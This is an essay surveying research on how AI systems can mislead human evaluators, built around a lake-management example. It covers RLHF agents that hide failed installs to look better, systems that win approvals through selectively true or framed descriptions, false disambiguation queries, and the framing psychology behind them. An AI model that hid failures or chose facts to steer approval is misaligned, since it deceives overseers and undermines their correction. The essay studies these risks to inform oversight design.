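In an example with r = 5, the threshold is one half. CUDA installs successfully half the time, and p_H is 0.2. A hidden failure is worth −9 but appears to be worth −1. The policy of hiding failures is therefore worth (11 − 9)/2 = 1 on average but appears to be worth (11 − 1)/2 = 5. Open logging is worth 3.5 and appears to be worth the same, so RLHF selects the policy of hiding failures.

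Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, compared with a reference policy, if it makes the person overestimate results by more on average and also looks better to them. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the person's underestimation but achieves less. Suppose CUDA installs only 20% of the time and the person is suspicious, with p_H at 0.8. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the person who sees the resulting log estimates its worth at −7. An open attempt to install CUDA is worth −1, and the person estimates this correctly. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, a bad risk that looks better only because it shows that the agent is hiding nothing.

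Their main theorem says that these two faults cover every case of a certain kind. Assume that the true state fixes what the person sees. Take a policy that is best by appearances but not in truth, and compare it with one that is best in truth but not by appearances. The one that merely looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that, on average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

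If a policy looks better than the truly best one while being worse, either its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower.

Lang and colleagues leave out the case that matters most for the lake, in which the AI system itself tells the person what happened. Their example is a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. To exclude such cases, they assume that what the person sees depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. Treating a sent message as part of the state would bring descriptions back into the model, and the theorem's arithmetic would still hold. The main difference is that the software agent can only suppress messages that an installer produces, while the lake system writes the official's whole log.

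### What the official thought they were approving

A learner could make better use of a mistaken answer if it accounted for what the person believed when giving it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and evaluators watching a video approved because they thought it had grasped it. A learner that accounted for this belief could apply their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

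In their model, each feature of an outcome has a value to the person, and the person's rating is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly they believe each feature is present. For the lake, let c be the value of clear water and n the value of losing most of the native species. After the cheerful text, the official believes the water will be clear and the species will survive, so their rating is c. After the blunt text, their rating is c + n. If the ratings are 3 and −4, then n is −7.

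If the system only ever sends cheerful texts, it learns c but nothing about n. Ratings of 3 are equally consistent with an official who hates losing species and one who would welcome it. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. In their example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them, so the ratings are consistent with a goal that rewards security holes. If the learner knows which holes the evaluator noticed, adding a fifth piece whose hole the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the earlier mistake remains uncorrected.

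Modelling beliefs therefore helps only if the evaluators sometimes see what matters. Lang and colleagues had found the same limit when they compared ordinary RLHF with a version that was given a simulated person's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four of their tests, while the version given the beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the goal ambiguous.

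A real learner would not know exactly what an official believed. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of those beliefs is enough, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large AI models, but their work is theoretical. A good model of the official's beliefs lets a learner discount an uninformed yes, but a system with an aim of its own could also use it to predict which text will produce one.

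### Would an uncertain assistant want the truth?

A standard reply to worries about manipulation is the assistance game, in which a person and an AI system share a reward function that only the person knows. The system does well only if it learns what the person wants, so a false answer lowers the reward for both equally.

The invented officials show why this is persuasive. Suppose the system scores 1 for pursuing the goal the official would choose after the blunt text and 0 otherwise. Without asking, its best guess is native species, which is right 80% of the time. After the cheerful text, that is still its best guess whatever the official answers, so sending that text gains nothing. Sending the blunt text raises its success rate to 100%.

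Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, confirm the argument in a setting much like the hidden error message. An assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, and the attempt works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains both players 1 if CUDA is installed and loses them 2 if it isn't. Without a log, the person should not run it, and both get 0. With a log, the person can run it only when CUDA is installed, and both average 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches logging back on and reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the assistant has no private information, or can send the person unlimited messages without penalty, there is always a best pair of strategies in which it hides nothing.

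The lake system has a great deal of private information, and an official has limited time to read it. Emmons and colleagues doubt that people will always be able to understand and act on what an assistant sends. They also found cases where an assistant that fully shares the person's goal still does best by withholding or distorting information.

One case is a disambiguation query with a false description. A person is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, both with ordinary processors. To learn whether the person prefers machines with graphics chips for later jobs, the assistant displays one of the two as a graphics machine and records which one the person picks. In the lake example, this would mean telling an official that a harmless plan destroys 51 species, to find out whether they mind. The assistant has no incentive to mislead if the person can tell it their preferences.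 Stating preferences directly helps with computers, but people often cannot state a goal in full, which is why a system needs their answers about particular cases.

Another case involves human error. A person must choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, so the person expects that setting to be worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Under the standard model they use for this, the person gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual. The assistant is right to send the summary, but it knows in advance which facts the person can do without, unlike a system that is still learning what a healthy lake is.

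### When the assistant misreads the answer

The reply based on assistance games also assumes that the system interprets answers correctly. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop these games, discussed this assumption in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. In his off-switch game, a robot can act, shut itself down, or propose an action that a person may veto. The robot has a reason to ask only if it is unsure whether the action is good and if a veto would be evidence that the action is bad. When the person has read the cheerful text, the lack of a veto is very weak evidence that the plan is good.

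Suppose the lake system wrongly treats an official's answer as 95% reliable regardless of how it describes the lake. When an official says yes to the cheerful description, the system raises the probability that clear water is the right goal from 20% to 83%, although the correct figure is 22%. It then pursues clear water. Across all officials, it picks the right goal only 30% of the time, compared with 80% if it had never asked.

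This system treats the two texts as equally informative, so it has no incentive either to mislead the official or to avoid doing so. It may send the cheerful text because that text is shorter or because earlier training favoured its tone. It gains an incentive to mislead if it can predict that the cheerful text gets more approvals while its rule for learning goals still treats each approval as reliable evidence. Sending the cheerful text is then like asking the mother.

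Trial-and-error training can have the same effect without any such prediction. If designers score the system against the goal it has inferred, the cheerful text will score higher because it leads to the easier goal more often, and training will favour it. The assistance-game reply therefore protects against deliberate steering only if the model of people the system uses to learn from answers is at least as good as the one that shapes its wording.

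Hadfield-Menell describes a related failure in a repeated version of the off-switch game. Irrelevant features did little harm, because the system eventually ruled them out. But when the system lacked features that the person cared about, it could end up "confidently wrong", sometimes disobeying the person in the first round. A lake system with no variable for the wording of its own question lacks a feature of this kind.

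A bad model of the person can even make correction impossible for a while. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a robot helping a person build one of two block shapes. The robot assumes the person places blocks as if working alone. From a certain point, only a block at the side suits the shape the person wants, while a block at the side or on top suits the other shape equally well. If the robot initially gives the right shape probability b, a block at the side raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, the result is still less than one half, so the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. A robot that expects people to choose moves partly to inform it can avoid this failure. The person in this example has only two possible moves, like an official who can answer only yes or no.

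### When a description changes what someone wants

So far, the official has had a fixed goal that a description can obscure, but descriptions can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of decisions by letting the system's actions change the person's reward function. The changing part covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it includes an official's mistaken picture of the lake.

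Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing. In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's current ratings at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that serves his initial preferences will not expose him, but if he had started as a believer, it would keep him one.

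They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. The lake example has the same problem. Telling an official about the 51 species changes the answer, as does leaving them out, and the equations for rigging treat the two changes alike. Something outside the model, such as a designer's choice of default description, has to determine which one counts as informing the official.

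*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. It acknowledges that the right baseline depends on the setting, so an AI tutor, for example, might be compared with a human one. Such a limit would suit a recommendation system that changes people's tastes over months, but it would not catch the cheerful text, which can get an official to say yes without changing the official's preferences.

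## How far true but selective descriptions can move a rational person

The examples so far used invented figures for how many officials the cheerful and blunt texts would each persuade. Economists have worked out how many a selective description could persuade if the officials were ideally rational, meaning that they know what the describer wants and how it chooses what to report, and revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A describer can still get such officials to approve twice as many plans as deserve approval, without making a false statement.

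### Sixty approvals for thirty good plans

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants a just verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the result in full. The judge then updates the 30% using Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

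In the lake example, the system plays the prosecutor and the official plays the judge. Suppose 30 of 100 plans fit the official's idea of a healthy lake. The official cannot tell which, and says yes to any plan that is at least 50% likely to fit. The system reports one fact about each plan, which is whether the lake will still hold 63 species. All 30 good plans pass this test. So do 30 of the 70 bad plans, because they replace the lost native species with new ones. A plan that passes therefore has a 30 in 60 chance of being good, which is just enough for the official to say yes.

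| What the official receives | Plans approved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 0 | 70 |
| All the relevant facts | 30 | 100 |
| The species count only | 60 | 70 |

With the species count, the official is right about the 40 rejected plans and half of the 60 approved ones. That makes 70 correct answers, the same number the official would get by rejecting every plan unread, so the official gains nothing while the system gets 60 approvals. A learner that trusted each yes would rule out the official's real goal in half of the approved cases.

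The system cannot get more than 60 plans approved. A rational reader's beliefs must average to the starting probability, and here 40 plans fall to 0% while 60 rise to 50%, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The share of plans approved therefore can't exceed the starting probability divided by the lowest probability at which the official will approve. An official who required 90% would approve at most 0.3/0.9, or a third of the plans, and only one approval in ten would be a mistake. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that, if the reader is rational, the describer could not gain more under any other rules of communication, including rules that let it lie.

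A yes-or-no answer is easy for a learner to use, but it also lets the system gain from selective reporting. The system benefits when it raises the official's belief in some plans just past the threshold for a yes, and it loses nothing by lowering belief in plans the official would have rejected anyway. If the official answered with a probability instead, and the system's reward rose in proportion to it, selective reporting would gain nothing, because the average would stay at 30%.

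By contrast, a trusting official who starts with a probability of 60% says yes to every case without any report, so the system does best by reporting nothing.

Some stubbornness helps the official decide correctly. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) considers readers who move only part of the way from their starting belief to the one the evidence supports. An official who moves halfway needs evidence that justifies a 70% belief to reach 50%. By the same arithmetic, the system can then get at most 43 approvals out of 100, and the official is right 87 times instead of 70. But an official who moved less than two-sevenths of the way would reject even a plan that was certain to fit.

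All of this assumes that the describer fixes its reporting policy in advance and cannot depart from it when a result is unwelcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable where the law requires disclosure, or where a school commits to a coarse grading scheme. A trained AI system partly meets the condition, because training has largely settled how it describes plans before it sees a particular plan. It is much harder to assume that the official knows the system's policy. Engineers could estimate the policy by testing the system on many simulated lakes whose outcomes they know, and give the official the results.

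### What a self-interested account is worth

A description usually covers many facts, so an official might learn something useful from it even when the system serves its own aim. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, calculate how much a person can learn in this situation. In their model, the world is a list of n yes-or-no facts. A human tries to guess as many as possible correctly, while a single AI system's objective is to have the human guess "yes" as often as possible. The system sees every fact, and the human knows its reporting policy.

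If the human would get R₀ facts right unaided, then under any policy that is best for the system the human gets at most

(n + R₀) / 2

right on average. The system's favourite policy therefore removes at most half of the human's expected mistakes. Since anyone can get at least half the facts right unaided, the number of correct guesses rises by a factor of 3/2 at most. Despite the word "guarantees" in the title, this is a ceiling on the help the human can receive. The model's only floor is that a rational human who knows the policy does no worse on average than without a description.

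The proof relies on the fact that the system can always show the human two complete lists of facts, the real one and a decoy drawn at random from the possible ones, without indicating which is real. Wherever either list has a "yes", the human judges "yes" at least as likely as not and guesses it. This guarantees the system a certain number of yeses, and the false ones are the human's mistakes. A policy that is best for the system must produce at least as many yeses, which limits how often the human can be right.

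If the facts are independent, the human gains nothing, because the system can use the 3-in-7 trick on each fact separately and hold the human at exactly even odds on every doubtful "yes". This is harder when the facts depend on one another, because a report about one gives information about the others. Weak dependence helps the human only a little. If every combination of facts is at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence, the gain is at most 5% of the number of facts, or about three facts out of 63.

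Yachbes and Tardos also construct an example with six connected facts. Unaided, the human gets 3.1 of them right on average. Under the system's best policy, the human gets 3.9 right, an improvement of 26%. The human then guesses "yes" to five facts, though only 2.9 are true on average. The largest possible improvement is therefore between 26% and 50%, but nobody has found the exact figure.

Yachbes and Tardos measure the human's gain under whichever policy is best for the human among those that serve the system equally well, so even the 26% depends on the system choosing that policy. Five of the six facts start at exactly 50%, and the model allows the human to guess "yes" at even odds. A system with no reason to favor the human might therefore send nothing, which would leave the human at 3.1, because it could still collect five yeses.

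The effect of a selective description also depends on what the official can find out independently. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), one agent learns what to signal and another learns how to use the signals. When their aims conflict, the signals favour the sender if the receiver's own observations are poor, and the receiver if those observations are good. An official who can't read the simulation is like a receiver with very poor observations.

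### Why silence can give a system away

Older work on disclosure reaches a far more hopeful conclusion. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), Grossman considers a seller whose boxes hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie, since the buyer can count the apples later. If the label reads "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and may as well print the true number.

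Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always show everything, so he never gives a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full data would. Since a rational buyer's estimates are correct on average and none are too low, none can be too high either. The buyer therefore ends up with the same estimate as if the salesman had disclosed everything relevant.

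The cheerful text would fail badly with an official as sceptical as this buyer. Reading "a stable community of 63 species, including native fish", the official would assume the fewest native species consistent with those words, perhaps two. The system would then do better to admit that 12 native species survive, and the official would also learn that 51 have not survived.

The prosecutor avoids this problem by choosing what to find out, and he never orders the test that would separate the innocent from the guilty. Once he has a test result, hiding it gains him nothing, for the reason Milgrom gives. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their results still hold if the describer can conceal what it learned, provided that whatever it reports is verifiable and the reader knows what it investigated. They mention tobacco companies, which commission studies on smoking and can limit how precise those studies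 are.

For an AI system, the equivalent would be a simulation that counts species without recording which are native. The system would then not have that information, so a rule that it must disclose all the information it has would not prevent the omission. Designers would also need to control what it measures.

### When the official cannot take it all in

Grossman and Milgrom assume that the describer cannot lie, that the listener knows what the describer could have reported, and that the listener reads silence as bad news. They also assume that communicating and understanding the facts takes no time, effort or money.

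The ban on lying is the easiest to approximate. An official can't read the simulation, but an engineer can check whether 12 native species survive in it. Checking the claim against the real lake is harder. Grossman's buyer can return a box that holds fewer apples than the seller claimed, but an official who finds the native species missing after four years has no similar remedy.

The assumption that fails most seriously is that the official knows what the system could have reported. Anyone who buys a box of apples knows that it contains some number of them, but an official who has never imagined a plan that swaps one set of species for another won't notice that the text omits the number of native species. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which no official could do for a simulation with thousands of variables.

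Treating silence as bad news also becomes impractical when silence is unavoidable. A few sentences about 5,000 variables omit nearly all of them, and an official who assumed the worst about each omission would reject even good plans. The official must also know which facts are unfavourable to the system's goal, and a query about an ambiguous case may not reveal which candidate goal the system favours. Experiments can test whether real people read silence as bad news even in simple cases.

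Grossman recognises that some facts are hard for the listener to understand. To explain a contribution to the study of ulcers, a doctor would have to give the patient about four years of medical training. Saying "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is much quicker, but nobody can verify it. Grossman therefore restricts the argument to facts that are easy to state and check.

Milgrom analyses a buyer who can absorb only k of N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces. The buyer knows this and assumes that everything unreported is no better than the worst item shown.

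An example with invented numbers shows how little a true but selective report can convey. Suppose an official thinks a plan has a 30% chance of being good, and has time to check only five of its 5,000 variables. Each variable independently has a 90% chance of looking favourable if the plan is good and a 50% chance if it is bad. If the system picks the five, it can find favourable ones in practically any plan, so a rational official stays at 30%. If the five are drawn at random, all of them look favourable in 59% of good plans but only 3% of bad ones, so seeing the same five favourable values raises the official's estimate to 89%.

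### Readers who ignore the selection

An official who mistook the system's picks for a random draw would also move to 89%, without justification. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, call such a reader naive. In their model, an algorithm has all the information about a case but can show a person only a few of its features, and the objective for both is the best decision. A sophisticated reader takes into account why the algorithm chose those features.

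Sophisticated and naive readers need different descriptions, even with shared aims. Suppose an algorithm shows a lake's temperature whenever the plan is good and its depth whenever the plan is bad. A sophisticated official who knows this rule can tell whether the plan is good from which measurement appears, while a naive official learns only the temperature or depth. Guo and Spiess prove that a policy designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones. Finding the best policy for sophisticated readers is also computationally intractable in general, but finding the best one for naive readers is manageable if the number of facts shown has a fixed limit. They recommend designing for the naive reader.

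They illustrate this with a calculation based on 44 features of about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. It also beat showing all 43 features other than the price, because extra facts can mislead a naive reader, and an algorithm with access to the right answer can leave those facts out.

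An algorithm that can pick true facts to bring a naive reader's estimate closer to the right answer could use the same method to bring it closer to a wrong one. Guo and Spiess note that a misaligned selector could still deceive people in their scheme, mainly by failing to show the most relevant facts. Restricting a system to genuine entries from the simulation would thus stop it from inventing species counts but not from omitting the 51.

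### Claims that nobody can check

If nobody can check a description even afterwards, economists call it cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that an informed party whose aim differs somewhat from the listener's can then convey only which broad category the truth falls into.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version. A lake's future health is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants to give the plan a rating equal to that number, while the system's target is 0.1 higher. If the official believed exact figures, the system would add 0.1 to each one, so exact figures cannot be credible. But the system can credibly report whether the number is below or above 0.3. The official rates the plan 0.15 after hearing "below" and 0.65 after hearing "above". When the number is exactly 0.3, the system's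 target is 0.4, halfway between those ratings, so it gains nothing by misreporting which side the number is on.

For a bias of b, the dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2b. It reaches zero when b is 1/4, and at that point or beyond, a rational official learns nothing from the system. A smaller bias allows more and finer categories. Crawford and Sobel show that the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, if they settle on the most informative way of communicating. But Kamenica and Gentzkow found that when the describer commits to a policy in advance, closer preferences can reduce how much it communicates.

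The lecture assumes that the official knows b exactly, but in a disambiguation query, the official may not know whether the system leans towards clear water, native species or neither.

### A system that may be friend or foe

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a decision maker who doesn't know whether an AI system shares their aim or has the opposite one. The system can lie, but its report must agree with statistics the decision maker already has.

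Suppose 40 of 100 patients would benefit from a risky treatment. Treating one of them gains 1, and treating anyone else loses 1. Without more information, the best choice is to treat nobody, which gains 0. An attribute divides the patients into a group of 40 and a group of 60. The decision maker doesn't know how the attribute relates to the treatment, and the system reports this. In the best case, the group of 40 contains exactly the patients who would benefit, a friendly system says so, and the decision maker gains 40.

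A hostile system could report that nobody in the group of 40 would benefit but that two-thirds of the group of 60 would. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report matches the known total. The decision maker treats all 60, none of whom actually benefit, and loses 60.

Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting what the system sees. If 25% of patients need treatment, the decision maker can give it only an attribute that separates 1% of them from the other 99%. The system cannot claim that most of the 99% need treatment, because that would put the total far above 25%. At worst, it can get the 1% treated wrongly. The protection weakens when about half of all patients need treatment, since a hostile system could then get either the 1% or the 99% treated. Decision makers who trust the system more should reveal more to it, accepting larger possible losses for larger possible gains.

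A water office could copy this by letting the system's descriptions change its decision only for a rare type of plan. But it would need reliable records of how such plans turn out, and the available examples don't settle an ambiguous case. The size of the affected group is also a poor measure of the danger, because one mistaken yes can affect every later lake.

### Wording has no effect

In these models, the meaning of a message depends only on the cases in which the describer would send it. Suppose a system uses "replaces 51 native species" and "keeps the species count at 63 while renewing most of the community" for the same plans. A rational official who knows this draws the same conclusion from both. The wording matters only if the system's choice between them depends on the plan, in which case the choice is also evidence about the plan. The models therefore include the effect of selecting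 facts but no effect of framing. If real officials respond to tone, a describer could get more than 60 approvals from the 100 plans.

If rational officials knew that the system sends an equally cheerful text about every plan, they would learn nothing from it and would answer as they would have without it. For 90% of officials to choose clear water after reading the text, as in the earlier figure, most would have to expect in advance that plans spare the native species, or else take the text at face value.

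*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used the theory to score AI systems. One language model wrote messages supporting a claim, and the researchers measured how far those messages moved another model's stance on it. Stronger models moved it further, and reinforcement learning increased the effect even for a small model. But the messages were arguments in ordinary prose, so their wording could influence the reader as well as their facts. Separating the two effects requires experiments that change the wording while keeping the facts fixed.

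## Experiments on how wording and omission change people's answers

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) changed the wording of a question while keeping its facts fixed. They asked students to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read the same options described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

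Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so a perfectly rational reader would give the same answer to both versions. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at most 22% of people would choose the certain programme under either wording, and at most 28% would choose the gamble under either wording, so at least half would change their answer with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

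They explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost counts slightly less than the one before. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives a later estimate, in which the value of x lives grows as x to the power 0.88. Ignoring how people weigh probabilities, the gamble is then worth only 88% as much as the certain programme when readers count lives saved. When they count deaths, the gamble is about 95% as bad as the certain programme, so it becomes the better choice.

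A description can set the reference point without stating it. "Twelve native species survive" can lead the water official to compare the plan with a dead lake, while "The plan removes 51 native species" can lead the official to compare it with the lake as it is today. The two sentences give the same information to an official who knows that the lake has 63 native species.

### Surgery or radiation

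McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation, a decision that real patients face. Some read how many of every 100 patients were alive at each stage, and others read how many had died.

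| Stage | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18% of people who saw the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw the deaths. They suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients, so a water official's expertise may not be a protection either.

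McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery became more attractive when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving to each stage. These changes affect more than the wording, since a name lets readers draw on what they already believe about surgery, and life expectancy reduces the survival figures to a single average. A system that describes a simulation has to make similar choices, such as whether to report the lake's average clarity over fifty years or its clarity in each year.

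### Splitting a decision into parts

How a describer divides up a decision can also change people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular answers give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite answers give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Only 3% of people picked this better pair, but all 86 people in another group chose it when they saw the combined bets written out. A version with real money produced a similar pattern.

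An AI system managing a lake could exploit this without leaving anything out. It could ask an official about the water treatment in one query and the replacement of species in another, and get approval for a combination that the official would have refused as a single plan. The simple remedy is to present the whole plan in one query, because people choose consistently once they can see all of it.

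Dividing a gamble into stages can create a false sense of certainty. Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Before it began, players chose what they would get if they got through, either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the $30. Another group saw the same options as overall chances, 25% for $30 and 20% for $45, and only 42% chose the $30. Similarly, "once the new plants take hold, the native fish are certain to survive" could reassure an official even if the plants have only a one-in-four chance of taking hold.

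### How large the effect is

The original disease problem produced a gap of 50 percentage points, and later work has found gaps roughly half that size. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies closely modelled on the problem, in which 63% of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% chose it when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points. DeKay and colleagues varied almost everything about the problem, including whether human lives, animals, crops or money were at stake, and still found a gap of about 26 points.

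Researchers often report such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychology experiments with 36 samples and 6,344 people. For the 13 experiments as a group, it made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, in the United States or elsewhere. The disease problem had a d of 0.60, and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found nearly the same effect. Kühberger translates a d of 0.60 into the difference between a 36% and a 64% success rate, which is enough to turn a minority of officials into a majority. Choosing officials who are good with numbers would probably not help much, since he finds no consistent link between framing and either numeracy or thinking style.

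Critics have questioned whether the two versions of the disease problem mean the same thing. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the certain programme better than its counterpart in the other version. David Mandel argued that this kind of ambiguity caused most or all of the effect. In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) reran the experiment with more precise wording and found that the effect survived.

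People might also be harder to sway on a problem they take seriously. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports an experiment from the autumn of 2020 in which 1,000 Americans answered a version about relaxing COVID restrictions. The gap shrank to about 5 points and was not statistically significant. But seriousness probably doesn't explain the smaller gap. Among the 134 people who knew someone who had died of COVID, the gap was about 20 points, compared with 6 among those who did not, although the group of 134 was too small for a firm conclusion. Gaines also compared the result with 11 other estimates from 2020, most of which were at least as large as the one from the 36 samples. His wording may have reduced the gap, because it repeated the figure of 600 next to the 200 saved and so made the arithmetic easier. However, he did not make that change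 in the version about deaths, and the answers to that version differed most from the original ones.

The size of a framing effect depends more on the type of question than on the type of person. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found a d of 0.50 when different people saw different versions, though correcting for unpublished studies lowers the estimate. Health messages that stress what people gain by acting, or what they lose by not acting, differ in persuasiveness by only about 0.10. In studies of food, Kühberger reports, framing changed attitudes by 0.82 but intentions by 0.05. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, found a similar divide across 138 political experiments, where framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. When an official says yes, the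 answer has the consequences of an action but takes no more effort than giving an opinion, so the larger figures are probably the better guide.

Even these are much smaller than the invented 70-point gap between the cheerful and blunt texts about the lake. If such a gap is realistic, most of it must come from leaving out the 51 species rather than from the wording.

### What readers do with missing facts

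A one-sided account can sway people even when they know it is one-sided. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996), participants read about legal disputes and predicted how a jury would vote. Some read the background and one party's arguments, and others read both parties' arguments. Those who read one side knew they were missing the other side's arguments and could often have worked them out, but their predictions still leaned towards the side they had read. They were also more confident and less accurate than the people who had read both. Asking them to rate the strength of the missing side's case reduced the bias but did not remove it.

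The full-disclosure argument about the seller of apples predicts that buyers will treat silence as the worst possible news. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for accuracy, and the informed player earned more when the guess was high. Contrary to the prediction, informed players revealed high numbers and concealed low ones, and many guessers guessed too high when the other player stayed silent. Their guesses improved when they learned the true number after every round. A water official doesn't get such quick feedback, because the lake's species may take years to disappear.

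Those guessers knew exactly what was missing, which made their task easier than the one in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), where participants often didn't know that anything was missing. The researchers interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time, and answered four questions about each, such as which factors had mattered most and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four questions.

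The participants usually understood what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so, and instead derived one from an assumption about how the explanation worked. One explanation listed the smallest changes that would have raised the score, and seven of the nine participants concluded that the listed factors had mattered most. Another showed how the score would respond to changes in each factor, and all nine judged a factor's importance by the shape of its curve. Neither conclusion follows from what the explanation showed. An official who reads "a stable community of 63 species" and infers that the native species survive makes the same kind of mistake.

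Xuan and colleagues then showed participants all three explanations together. This supplied every missing answer but did not reliably correct the mistakes. Participants tended to stay with the explanation they found most intuitive. They took the others as confirmation where these seemed to agree, and otherwise ignored them. Adding the number of surviving native species to an appendix might therefore do little to correct an official who has already decided that the species survive.

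A follow-up with 316 people measured how often readers notice that an explanation lacks information they need. Each person studied one type of explanation and then answered ten questions about new applicants. Six of the questions could not be answered from the explanation, so the right response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". Xuan and colleagues compared three groups. The first had only the explanations and a short note on what they communicated. The second had also practised with a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation could not support a user's conclusion. The third had practised with a chatbot that did this and also supplied an explanation that could support it. Nobody could use a chatbot during the test.

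| Preparation | Gaps noticed: explanation listing each factor's contribution | Gaps noticed: explanation showing response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that pointed out gaps | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that pointed out gaps and filled them | 66% | 61% |

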